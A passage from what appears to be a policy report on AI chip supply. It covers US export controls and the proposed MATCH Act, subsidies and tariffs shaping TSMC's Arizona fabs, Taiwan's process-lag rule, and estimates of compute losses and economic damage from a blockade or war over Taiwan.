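Chip controls can take effect within days, as the November rule did. A ban on selling equipment works more slowly because the machines China already has keep running. If the MATCH Act ends sales of DUV machines in August 2027, those delivered just before the deadline would enter volume production by August 2028, assuming that installing and qualifying a machine takes up to a year, as it does elsewhere. The ban would begin to reduce output only after that, and later still if Chinese companies stocked up first.

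Restrictions on servicing could take effect sooner, because fabs depend on ASML's engineers for repairs and updates. But Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. If so, a servicing ban would reduce output at first but later help Chinese toolmakers.

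A new equipment law would therefore do little to change an AI race that ends in 2027 or 2028. China's disadvantage then would come mostly from the existing EUV ban and from controls on chips and foundry services.

### Whether the controls backfire

Many supporters and critics of the controls disagree partly because they expect different AI timelines. If AI can take over AI research by 2028, the number of chips each country has by then matters most, and a Chinese chipmaking-tool industry that matures in 2035 comes too late. If the decisive advances come in the 2040s, China has time to replace foreign suppliers, and the controls may have helped it do so by giving Chinese toolmakers a protected market.

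The evidence for a short-term lead is fairly strong. Huawei lost access to TSMC, and its current supplier, SMIC, wastes more than half the chips it makes. The largest known exception is the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through an intermediary. Those dies were valuable because SMIC could not easily supply as many, which also points to a lead.

Evidence also suggests that the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers. Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. If it keeps rising by about three percentage points a year, it will reach half around 2034. This projection is crude, and foreign lithography machines will probably be replaced last because they are the hardest to replace. The law firm Skadden (2020) had already warned that the rule against Huawei could push foreign chipmakers towards equipment from outside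 the United States.

Foreign toolmakers would also lose revenue that funds their research. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a financial interest in making this argument, but Bernstein's figures are consistent with it. Losing Chinese sales would harm ASML less now than in a slump, because customers elsewhere have already booked almost all of its EUV capacity through 2027.

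It is harder to show that China would have stayed dependent without the controls. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, years before the action against Huawei. The H200 sales are a partial test, because some US officials hoped they would slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. China restricted imports and told companies to use domestic processors. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong are as many chips as Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026, and each is somewhat faster on paper than a 910C.

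By then, China had been under chip controls for three years and had reason to fear that the United States would cut it off again. Its officials also reportedly worried that chips routed through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Selling chips in 2026 didn't reverse the policy, but we can't tell from that what China would have done if the United States had never restricted them.

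The backlash argument therefore applies most strongly to the proposed ban on DUV machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which cars and household electronics need, and the industry is counting on new Chinese memory production to bring memory prices down. A ban would restrict both but do little to reduce AI chip output before late 2028. Controls on foundry services cost much less, because TSMC can sell the same capacity to other customers.

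The effect of export controls is hardest to judge if general AI arrives in the early 2030s, as in Metaculus's forecast of October 2032 for the first such system. By then a DUV ban would have had several years to reduce Chinese output, but China might also be starting to use its own EUV machines. The United States could loosen chip controls quickly, as it did in January 2026. Equipment controls would be harder to undo, because the MATCH Act would stop a future president from lifting them unilaterally, and Chinese fabs that had switched to local machines would have less reason to return to ASML.

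## Subsidies, tariffs and Taiwan's own rules: who decides where fabs stand

The United States can forbid TSMC to serve a customer, but no American law can make it build a fab in Arizona, so Washington has to pay the company or threaten to tax its imports. Taiwan's government can refuse to let TSMC use its newest processes abroad. The table shows the measures each government was using in early December 2026.

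| Instrument | What it does | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act award | up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans | final since November 2024 |
| US investment tax credit | returns 35% of spending on plant and machines | construction must begin by 31 December 2026 |
| Narrow US chip tariff | 25% on a few types of AI chip | in force since January 2026, with wide exemptions |
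| Broad US chip tariff | would tax most imported chips | threatened but not announced |
| US–Taiwan memorandum | gives companies that build in America tariff-free quotas | signed in January 2026; chip quotas await the broad tariff |
| Taiwan's process-lag rule | keeps TSMC's foreign fabs behind its newest process | in force, but officials have described it in two ways |

### The grant and the tax credit

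The CHIPS Act award supports the first three Arizona fabs. TSMC expected them to cost more than $65 billion, so the grant covers about a tenth of that. The US Department of Commerce announced preliminary terms on 8 April 2024 and the final award on 15 November, according to AZ Big Media (2024).

NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, a summary from the agency that runs the programme, lists the conditions on TSMC's grant and loans. The government pays the grant as TSMC reaches construction, production and commercial milestones, and it lends against money that TSMC has invested. TSMC must file financial and progress reports and has agreed not to buy back shares for five years, with some exceptions. The CHIPS Act also restricts recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

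The tax credit is worth much more. Congress set it at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in July 2025 for plants that enter service in 2026 or later. A company that owes little US tax can take the credit as cash.

TSMC's planned $22.6 billion project in Texas would cost $4.3 billion more than the same project in Taiwan, based on Exyte's two-to-one ratio for construction costs. *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026), a CNBC interview with TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, gives a ratio of four or five to one, which would raise the extra cost to $6.5–6.9 billion. A 35% credit on the whole budget would be $7.9 billion, enough to cover the extra cost under either ratio. A grant of 10% of the budget would cover about half of the lower estimate or a third of the higher one. However, some of the spending won't qualify for the credit, and neither the credit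 nor the grant covers the higher cost of running an American fab.

The 2025 law kept the credit's original deadline, so construction has to begin by the end of 2026. A company can meet the deadline by starting substantial physical work or by spending 5% of a project's cost. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, 27 days before the deadline. TSMC says it is building to meet demand, but a credit this large is a strong reason to start in December instead of January. Construction of the Texas fab would begin in 2027, so it could miss the credit unless TSMC does enough early work or Congress extends the deadline.

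### The tariff in force and the tariff still threatened

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. President Trump used it for chips on 14 January 2026. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites a finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs.

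The tariff is very narrow. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) lists two bands of performance and memory speed, and the 25% rate applies only to chips in either band. The first band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 units of total processing performance, a measure also used in export controls. Nvidia's H200 falls in the first band, and the newer B200 is above both.

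Even an H200 is exempt if it goes to a large American data centre, a research laboratory, a startup or a public agency, among other uses. The tax therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

The exemption for data centres is provisional. The Commerce Department had to report on that market by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate that taxing data centres' chips would cost the American economy $90 billion a year, but it comes from a technology industry group with an interest in a high figure. Ending the exemption alone would probably cost much less, because Blackwell chips such as the B200 would still fall outside the tariff.

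The threat to TSMC comes from the second phase outlined in the proclamation, which would place "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips after trade talks end, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that this tariff was coming and would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. It had not appeared by 26 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026).

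At the December ground-breaking, Trump said he had imposed tariffs to reward companies that build in America and penalise those that don't, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. Most of TSMC's chips were not yet subject to such a tariff.

### What Taiwan got for promising investment

The United States and Taiwan signed two documents in 2026. A memorandum on investment, dated 15 January, contains the terms for chips, and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, from February, covers trade more generally. According to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan's government must submit the February agreement to its legislature before it enters into force.

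Under the memorandum, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide credit guarantees of at least $250 billion for further investment. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in November that companies would plan their investments themselves and that the economics ministry would only compile the totals, according to 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. Taiwan's government has therefore promised an amount of investment that depends largely on TSMC.

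In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States can import a limited amount free of Section 232 tariffs. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* gives the limits. While an approved plant is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariffs. Once the plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

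For a fab planned to make 20,000 wafers a month, the quota would be 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The finished fab would add 20,000, so the company could still supply 50,000 a month without paying the tariff, with 40% of them made in America. Cheng says the tariff on chips above the quota would be at most 15%.

The formula rewards large projects, but a pledge earns nothing until construction is approved. The quotas also have no effect until a broad tariff exists. According to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), Cheng said in June that Taiwan wanted to settle the quotas and the list of exempt goods first, and that as for the tariff, "the later the better".

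Part of the bargain changed in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, according to Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The US government is now proposing a 15% general tariff on Taiwan under another law. The ruling did not affect Section 232, and the United States has applied the memorandum's terms to goods such as car parts since May.

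### Taiwan's limit on what TSMC can build abroad

Taiwan wants TSMC's newest process to stay on the island. Officials used to describe the limit on fabs abroad as "N-1", meaning that they must be at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025 officials began to speak of "N-2", or two generations. An amendment passed in 2025 also lets the government refuse large investments abroad on national security grounds. Neither American fact sheet on the 2026 agreements mentions the generation limit.

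TSMC's first two Arizona fabs comply easily, but the later ones are much closer to the limit, as the table shows. Dates after 2026 are plans, except for the last two in Arizona, which are estimates based on TSMC's construction schedule.

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and its 4 nm version | first half of 2020 (5 nm) | fourth quarter of 2024 (4 nm) | about 4.5 years |
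| 3 nm | end of 2022 | third quarter of 2027 | a little over 4.5 years |
| 2 nm | fourth quarter of 2025 | April to August 2028 | about 2.5 years |
| 1.4 nm | second half of 2028 | around the beginning of 2030 | 1–1.5 years |

TSMC has introduced a new process generation every two to three years since 2020. When the fifth Arizona fab is ready to make 1.4 nm chips, the newest process in Taiwan will probably be 1.4 nm or the one after it. The fab could satisfy N-1 if that next process is on time, but it would have to wait some years under N-2.

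Taiwanese officials can permit or delay the third American fab by deciding whether TSMC's A16, an improved version of its 2 nm process, counts as a separate generation. If it does, 2 nm will be two generations behind once 1.4 nm production starts in Taiwan in late 2028; otherwise, it will be only one behind. A delay would hurt Taiwan, however, because the quotas depend on construction in the United States.

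### Policy dates and TSMC's plans

| Date | American policy | Change in TSMC's plans |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | ban on making Huawei's chips | first fab, for $12 billion |
| August–December 2022 | CHIPS Act becomes law in August | second fab |
| April 2024 | preliminary grant terms | third fab |
| November 2024 | final grant | none; second fab still due in 2028 |
| March 2025 | threats of chip tariffs since January | $100 billion more, for three fabs and two packaging plants |
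| January 2026 | narrow tariff on the 14th, memorandum on the 15th | second fab moves from 2028 to 2027 |
| July 2026 | broad tariff still pending | $100 billion more, for four fabs |

TSMC's announcements follow American policy closely. Stein (2026) writes in *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* that the March 2025 pledge was part of an agreement with Trump and Lutnick. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that TSMC would commit to more fabs as part of talks to lower tariffs on Taiwan. According to Focus Taiwan, Wei didn't respond directly to the report when he spoke to investors three days later.

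Construction follows policy much less closely. The final grant did not bring the delayed second fab forward. TSMC moved it up only in 2026, and Wei said American customers had asked it to. Intel also won an award of up to $7.9 billion in November 2024, but postponed its Ohio fabs three months later because it lacked customers.

TSMC's customers could offer it orders. Tim Cook said at the December ceremony that Apple had promised to be the first customer of the first Arizona fab. The fab will make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to Mint. AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there.

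TSMC has reason to favor this explanation, because its shareholders would object to expensive fabs built to please a president, while Trump has reason to credit his tariffs. Huang told CNBC that the July investment reflected both customer demand and strong government support. Customer demand and government policy are also hard to separate, because an American company that fears a tariff on imported chips has more reason to ask TSMC for chips made in Arizona.

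Taiwan's power supply may also have been a factor. Wei told investors in January that he was concerned about whether it could keep up with TSMC's expansion. The economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry but gave no supporting figures.

Judging by the dates, American money and threats probably brought TSMC to Arizona and increased its pledges, while customers determined how soon it equipped the fabs. If so, a fall in AI demand would slow the later fabs even if the tariff threat remained.

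### Why 30% and 40% are not rival forecasts

Lutnick's targets of 40% and then 50% for cutting-edge chips, up from less than 2%, are shares of American demand, which Intel and Samsung can also help meet. TSMC's forecast of about 30% for Arizona is instead a share of the company's own worldwide capacity for 2 nm and newer processes, so it leaves out its 3 nm and 4 nm fabs there.

Converting one into the other requires defining American demand. Suppose it means chips used in the United States, and that the country uses a quarter of the world's leading-edge chips, the same share as for chips in general. If TSMC makes 90% of these leading-edge chips and 30% of its output of them comes from Arizona, Arizona would make 27% of the world's supply, which is more than the country uses. But American data centres probably use far more than a quarter of the world's AI chips, so Arizona would meet a smaller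 share of that demand.

American demand could instead mean the chips that American companies order, wherever they end up. If those companies buy three-quarters of TSMC's leading-edge output, Arizona's 30% share of that output would meet 40% of their demand. Lutnick could therefore reach his first target without TSMC moving more production than it has announced, though he could miss it under a stricter definition of American demand.

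The starting figure also depends on which chips are counted. The proclamation's 10% covers chips of all kinds that the United States "fully manufactures", while Lutnick's 2% covers only the most advanced. A processor made in Arizona but packaged in Taiwan is hard to count as fully manufactured in the United States.

### What changes in law on American soil

American agencies can inspect a fab in Arizona, subpoena its records and search it with a warrant, but in Taiwan they need cooperation from TSMC or the Taiwanese authorities. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world for data on their orders and inventories. TSMC replied but withheld details about individual customers. The department could compel an American plant to provide such records, and TSMC's CHIPS Act award already requires it to report on the Arizona project.

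The government can also influence what an American fab makes. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must periodically renew, lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones and direct scarce materials to particular uses. The government can also insist on buying American-made chips for weapons or intelligence work, but this is practical only if an American fab makes the right kind.

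Courts still restrict emergency powers, as the 2026 tariff ruling shows. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over an AI chip fab, or order it to stop, would likewise need a law that clearly allowed it.

Chips made in Arizona are also subject to American export law from the start, and American police and prosecutors can enforce it. In Taiwan, sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in itself in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese government planned to make it one, partly because of its commitments in the trade agreement. The United States needs less help from Taiwan to enforce export controls on chips made in an American fab. But until TSMC opens its Arizona packaging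 plant, many of these chips still pass through Taiwan for packaging, and Taiwanese law applies to them there.

Taiwan also keeps its authority over the parent company. It can refuse to let TSMC transfer its next manufacturing process to Phoenix, though it can't send inspectors there.

### What still comes from abroad

American fabs still need foreign machines because, according to the January proclamation, the United States can't make enough advanced lithography and etching tools for its own needs. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that the general tariffs proposed in November would exempt most chipmaking equipment, including the ASML machines that TSMC imports, but not some parts for testing chips.

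Tariffs on materials create a similar problem. A 15% US tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, took effect on the day TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, reports that chip companies with American investments can get exemptions. Without exemptions, the tariff would make it more expensive to run a fab in the United States, even though the policy is meant to bring fabs there.

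TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and expects the expanded site to need 18,000. Taiwan's government is negotiating special visas for Taiwanese staff, which suggests that TSMC can't yet fill the specialist jobs locally. The City of Phoenix says the first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, so TSMC has shown that it can transfer a working process and train people to run it.

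The city also calls the planned campus an "independent" manufacturing cluster, but that is true only of processes already installed there. If Taiwan stopped sending engineers and designs, the Arizona fabs could keep making their existing chips for as long as parts and materials arrived, but they wouldn't get the next generation. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona that could eventually change this. Wei estimates that it takes five to seven years to develop a process and bring it into production, so a centre that began such work in 2030 would not put its own process into a fab until the mid-2030s.

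## A blockade or war: losing Taiwan's fabs

If a blockade or a war stopped chip exports from Taiwan, data centres elsewhere would keep running but would almost stop growing. The interruption could last months if the fabs survived, and many years if they didn't.

### What keeps running and what stops

AI chips already in data centres would keep working if Taiwan's fabs were lost. In March 2026 Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts of computing capacity each by the end of the year, and both could keep using it to train and serve models.

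Installed chips would also become more valuable. Patel says new chips are so scarce that AI companies have rented Nvidia's older H100 for as much as $2.40 an hour, although it costs only about $1.40 an hour over five years. After a cutoff, owners would keep old chips longer and newcomers would struggle to rent any. CoreWeave, a large chip-rental company, has committed more than 98% of its computing power to contracts longer than three years.

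Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade. AI compute now grows 2.6-fold a year, so each year's additions equal 160% of the compute that existed at the start of the year. If additions fell by 90%, compute would grow by 16% in the first year, about as much as it now grows in two months. If additions stayed at that reduced level for three years, compute would reach about 1.5 times its starting size, instead of almost 18 times on the current trend.

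### How much Intel, Samsung and Arizona could supply

Patel estimates that without Taiwan, the world could add perhaps 10 gigawatts of AI chips a year from Intel and Samsung, and 20 at most, instead of the hundreds he expects by the end of the decade. He gives no calculation, but wafer estimates allow a rough check.

Epoch AI estimates that 3.8 million advanced logic wafers were made in 2025. If TSMC made 90% of them, its rivals made 380,000, enough for about 7 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Bloomberg Economics, using 2024 data, puts Taiwan's share of the world's cutting-edge logic capacity at 62%. If the other 38% of Epoch's wafers were made outside Taiwan, they would be enough for about 26 gigawatts. Patel's range falls between these two results.

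His range is probably too high for the first few years. Samsung gets about two-thirds as many working chips from a 2 nm wafer as TSMC does, and much of Intel's capacity makes PC processors on older processes. PC makers would want more of those processors because AMD and Apple would lose their supply from TSMC. Nvidia and Google couldn't simply send their existing designs to Intel or Samsung, because getting a chip working on a new process takes years, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. In March, Patel knew of hardly any AI chips at Samsung apart from one new Nvidia product and Tesla's chips for robots.

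Chips made at TSMC's Arizona fabs wouldn't need the redesign, but Patel doesn't mention these fabs when he gives his range. The table assumes that each fab makes 20,000 wafers a month and that every wafer is as useful as a 3 nm wafer for Rubin.

| | Taiwan stops in early 2027 | Taiwan stops in early 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | current level | up to 18 times as much, if growth continues |
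| Normal additions | over 20 GW a year | 100–200 GW a year |
| Intel and Samsung | about 5 GW a year after redesign | 10–20 GW a year |
| Arizona wafers | one fab, about 4 GW a year | three fabs near full output, about 13 GW a year |
| Packaging in Arizona | none until early 2028 | Amkor's and TSMC's plants open |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and Micron | the same, plus SK Hynix in Indiana |

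Normal additions are Patel's figure for American data centres in 2026 and his EUV ceiling for 2030.

In 2027 the Arizona fab could make processors but not finished accelerators. Workers would still be installing machines in the second fab and would need help from Taiwanese engineers to qualify them. By 2030, Arizona, Intel and Samsung could together supply 23–33 gigawatts a year, but annual additions would still be two-thirds to almost nine-tenths below normal. Losing Taiwan's fabs in 2030 would remove far more new chips than losing them in 2027, but developers would already have many more installed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, also think it unlikely that the United States will have any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

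All these figures hold only if South Korea can keep exporting, which it probably could during a blockade of Taiwan. But Bloomberg Economics expects a war between the United States and China to disrupt Korean and Japanese ports and cut South Korea's output by 23%. Such a war could cut off most of the world's high-bandwidth memory as well as Samsung's Korean fabs, leaving even processors made in Arizona without memory.

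### Why replacement takes years

Destroyed fabs would be a much bigger problem than fabs that survive a blockade, because they would have to be replaced. Bloomberg Economics thinks surviving fabs could still take months to resume exports if they had stood idle for lack of materials.

If TSMC made 3.4 million advanced wafers in 2025, replacing that output would take about 14 new fabs, each making 20,000 wafers a month. At Tom's Hardware's estimate of $25–35 billion for a 2 nm fab, they would cost $350–490 billion, which is small compared with the cost of a war. Construction time would be a bigger obstacle than money. At the pace of TSMC's third Arizona fab, American fabs started in January 2027 would reach full output between early 2031 and spring 2032. That assumes builders could start all 14 at once, but TSMC starts a new fab in Arizona about every nine months. If TSMC's output grows by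 25% a year, replacing what it makes in Taiwan in 2030 would take about 40 fabs.

ASML would need years to replace Taiwan's EUV machines. The world will have roughly 340 of these machines at the start of 2027. If half are in Taiwan, replacing them would take all of ASML's planned output for two years, leaving none for memory makers. Airlifting the existing machines out of Taiwan isn't practical during a blockade, because each fills several planes.

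New chipmaking machines also contain chips made in Taiwan. Patel points out that toolmakers need Taiwan's chips to build the machines that chipmakers need, though he adds that lithography machines don't use very advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 31% of the world's less advanced logic chips, so most of that supply would remain. ASML needs few chips compared with a carmaker, and governments could give it priority. Losing Taiwan's chips would therefore probably delay new machines but not stop them.

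The engineers would have to move too. In an earlier interview alongside Patel, Jon Y, who runs the semiconductor channel Asianometry, said that process knowledge passes from master to apprentice and that an engineer may know only etching. A fab therefore needs whole teams, and airlifting a few senior people wouldn't be enough. Modern Diplomacy's *The ‘Silicon Drain’* (2025) also argues that Taiwan's advantage comes more from its workers' unwritten knowledge than from its machines.

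Engineers can take some of this knowledge with them. After the researcher Liang Mong Song and other engineers left TSMC for Samsung, Samsung won much of Apple's business. When Liang later joined China's SMIC, SMIC caught up quickly. But both companies already had fabs. Engineers evacuated to Arizona could improve the fabs there, but most other engineers would have to wait for new fabs to be built.

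Spare capacity built in advance would shorten the wait, but few customers want to pay for it. Stratechery argues that companies seldom spend money to protect themselves against a war that may never happen, and that shortages at TSMC are more likely to push them towards Intel and Samsung. Tesla's contract with Samsung in Texas may be an exception, since Patel thinks Musk considers the risk in Taiwan huge.

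### How long Taiwan could run its fabs under blockade

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD's *Power Under Pressure* (2025), the transcript of an event about a simulated energy siege of the island. A blockade could therefore shut down the fabs even if they were never attacked.

The most detailed public study is a series of 26 war games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), set in 2028 and each covering up to 20 weeks. For each week, one model estimated how many ships were available, a second how many got through, and a third how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 19 games in which each side's level of escalation was fixed, from coast guard inspections to strikes on the Chinese mainland, and five in which the players chose it.

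The researchers' baseline assumes that no ship reaches Taiwan. Coal would run out in week nine, and electricity would fall to 20% of its normal level, enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would then stop. With bigger stocks and other measures, Taiwan would still have 80% of its normal electricity in week eight. If it relied more on gas and less on coal and nuclear power, it would be down to 20% by week eight.

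Outside help could reverse the decline, but with heavy losses. In one game, American and Taiwanese convoys ran supplies in from Japan while China attacked the ships. Electricity fell to 35% and then recovered fully within the 20 weeks. The convoys lost over a hundred merchant ships, and the two sides lost hundreds of aircraft and suffered thousands of casualties. If China bombed the power grid itself, Taiwan had great difficulty maintaining its electricity supply.

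The games measured electricity, not chip output, so they can't show how many weeks of production the fabs would lose. The government would have to decide whether to supply electricity to TSMC before homes and hospitals. The state power company, Taipower, told the Taipei Times (2026) that it doesn't give chipmakers priority over other industrial users. Taipower also expects electricity demand to grow more than twice as fast over the next decade as in the last, so Taiwan may need even more fuel by 2030.

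China could stop Taiwan's chip exports while letting in food and fuel. In the CSIS panel, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war, and that China could justify one as enforcement of its own laws, including laws on making or exporting chips. Bloomberg Economics describes a similar inspection regime in which Chinese forces stop only some ships and require aircraft to declare their cargo. Such a regime could single out AI accelerators. America's allies would find it harder to decide whether to resist it than whether to resist an invasion.

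### What the economic studies count

Bloomberg Economics modelled five futures for the Taiwan Strait, from war to reconciliation. It added up the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, it assumed that factories cut production in proportion to the chips they lose. A blockade would therefore reduce output of advanced electronics by 60% and of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, the reductions outside China would be 75% and 65%, because China would also stop exporting its own chips.

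Vision of Humanity reports a separate estimate by the Institute for Economics and Peace, and the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites one by the research firm Rhodium Group.

| Source | Event | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | war between the US and China | $10.6 trillion, 9.6% of world output |
| Bloomberg Economics | blockade for a year | 5.3% of world output |
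| Vision of Humanity | full-scale conflict | $10 trillion |
| Vision of Humanity | blockade | $2.7 trillion, 2.8% of world output |
| Stimson Center, citing Rhodium | blockade for a year | $1.6 trillion in chip-using industries alone |

Estimates for a war agree more closely than those for a blockade. The Institute for Economics and Peace expects a blockade to shrink Taiwan's economy by almost 40%, while Bloomberg Economics expects a fall of 12.5% in a blockade and 40% in a war. The damage depends heavily on how far manufacturers can work around a missing part. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are harder to stockpile or replace than oil, because a manufacturer that switches chips must change its software and certify the product again. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, Bloomberg's estimate of the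 loss from a war would rise above 15% of world output.

Bloomberg assumes for simplicity that each crisis lasts a year, though it expects a blockade to end much sooner. It warns that its model may understate the financial shock, because American markets and investment depend heavily on AI. The main figures measure lost output in the first year, so they leave out most of the cost of a chip shortage that lasts into the 2030s.

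### Whether the chips protect Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan and Washington believe that the island's chip industry helps protect it from attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. The reasoning is that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

The economic estimates give the first claim some support. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China loses 8.9% of its output and the United States loses 3.2%, mostly because of missing chips. But American export controls have weakened this protection where AI is concerned. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China has less to lose from a halt in advanced chips now that it can't buy most of them. It would still lose the ordinary chips in its phones, cars and machines.

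The second claim is harder to support from the record. The United States sent an aircraft carrier through the strait during the 1996 crisis, long before American AI companies depended on TSMC. In 2024, when they depended on it for nearly all their chips, Donald Trump suggested during his campaign that Taiwan should pay for its own defence. American policy has thus become less certain as this dependence has grown, which suggests that chips are at most one of several reasons for the United States to defend Taiwan.

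The lack of an attack so far doesn't prove that the shield works. Swift complained that officials credit their own strategy whenever a war doesn't happen, without studying why it didn't.

Critics of American industrial policy say that moving fabs to Arizona makes Taiwan less safe. GZERO Media's *Biden, chips, and the silicon shield* argues that each fab moved to Arizona gives the United States less reason to protect the island. Phillips's master's thesis, *From Unconditional to Conditional* (2026), expects a period of vulnerability from 2027 to 2030, as new fabs open around the world and American commitments become less certain. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues the opposite, that joint investment ties American interests more closely to Taiwan's.

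The construction schedules suggest that any weakening will come later than Phillips expects. In early 2030 Arizona will have only about three fabs near full output, so the United States will still depend on Taiwan for most of its AI chips throughout the period he describes. His concern about American commitments doesn't depend on that schedule.

Moving chip production to Arizona also reduces what China could gain by attacking Taiwan. If American companies could get enough chips from Arizona, losing Taiwan's supply would do them less harm. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick conclude that China may believe it is running out of time to slow American AI by attacking. On their argument, the transition is the dangerous period, and building the Arizona fabs faster would shorten it.

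### Falling behind in AI as a motive for attack

Stratechery takes this reasoning further, arguing that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC's fabs, which it could do with missiles, without invading. The article therefore recommends that the United States sell Nvidia chips to China and let Huawei use TSMC, so that China also needs the fabs, but ban sales of chipmaking machines to China. China refused to let in most of the H200s it could have bought in 2026, which is evidence against the Nvidia part of this plan.

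A cutoff would greatly narrow the gap between Nvidia and Huawei in new chips. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If Nvidia lost 90% of its output and Huawei lost none, that figure would rise to 20%. Huawei might produce more than Nvidia for a time, since Nvidia would have almost nowhere to package its chips.

The gap in installed chips would remain, however, because American developers would keep their existing chips and China would need years to catch up at Huawei's present output. China also couldn't count on using captured fabs. Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to a Taiwan under Chinese control, which would cut the fabs off from American parts.

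It is also unclear whether China's leaders think in these terms. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that unification is above all a political question for Beijing, and it isn't known whether Xi Jinping expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, any time soon. China has put more effort into practical uses of AI, such as robotics, than into AGI. Defense One (2025), covering a hearing on AGI, reports that Chinese state media increasingly discuss AGI arriving by 2029, but press articles are weak evidence of the leadership's plans.

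The consequences of failure are another reason not to attack. *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham's report on the CSIS games, concludes that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China and could lead to a large war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, treats preventive attack as a danger that depends on several conditions, not as a necessary result of a race.

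Timing is one such condition. Destroying the fabs would probably come too late to stop decisive AI that arrives in 2027 or 2028, and if decisive AI arrives in the 2040s, China has time to wait. The motive is strongest if Chinese leaders expect the United States to gain a decisive lead in the early 2030s using chips that Taiwan hasn't yet made.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the motive for an attack by making American AI better able to survive one. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its nuclear weapons to make a first strike pointless. For chips, the equivalent would be enough fabs, packaging plants and memory outside Taiwan to keep new chips coming, which the United States won't have before the 2030s.

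## Proposals to limit or count chip production by international agreement

Leading-edge fabs are few and hard to hide, so several researchers have proposed that governments agree to monitor them, cap their output or shut them down. Such an agreement would go further than export controls, which restrict who can buy chips but not how many the world makes.

### Five measures at the fab

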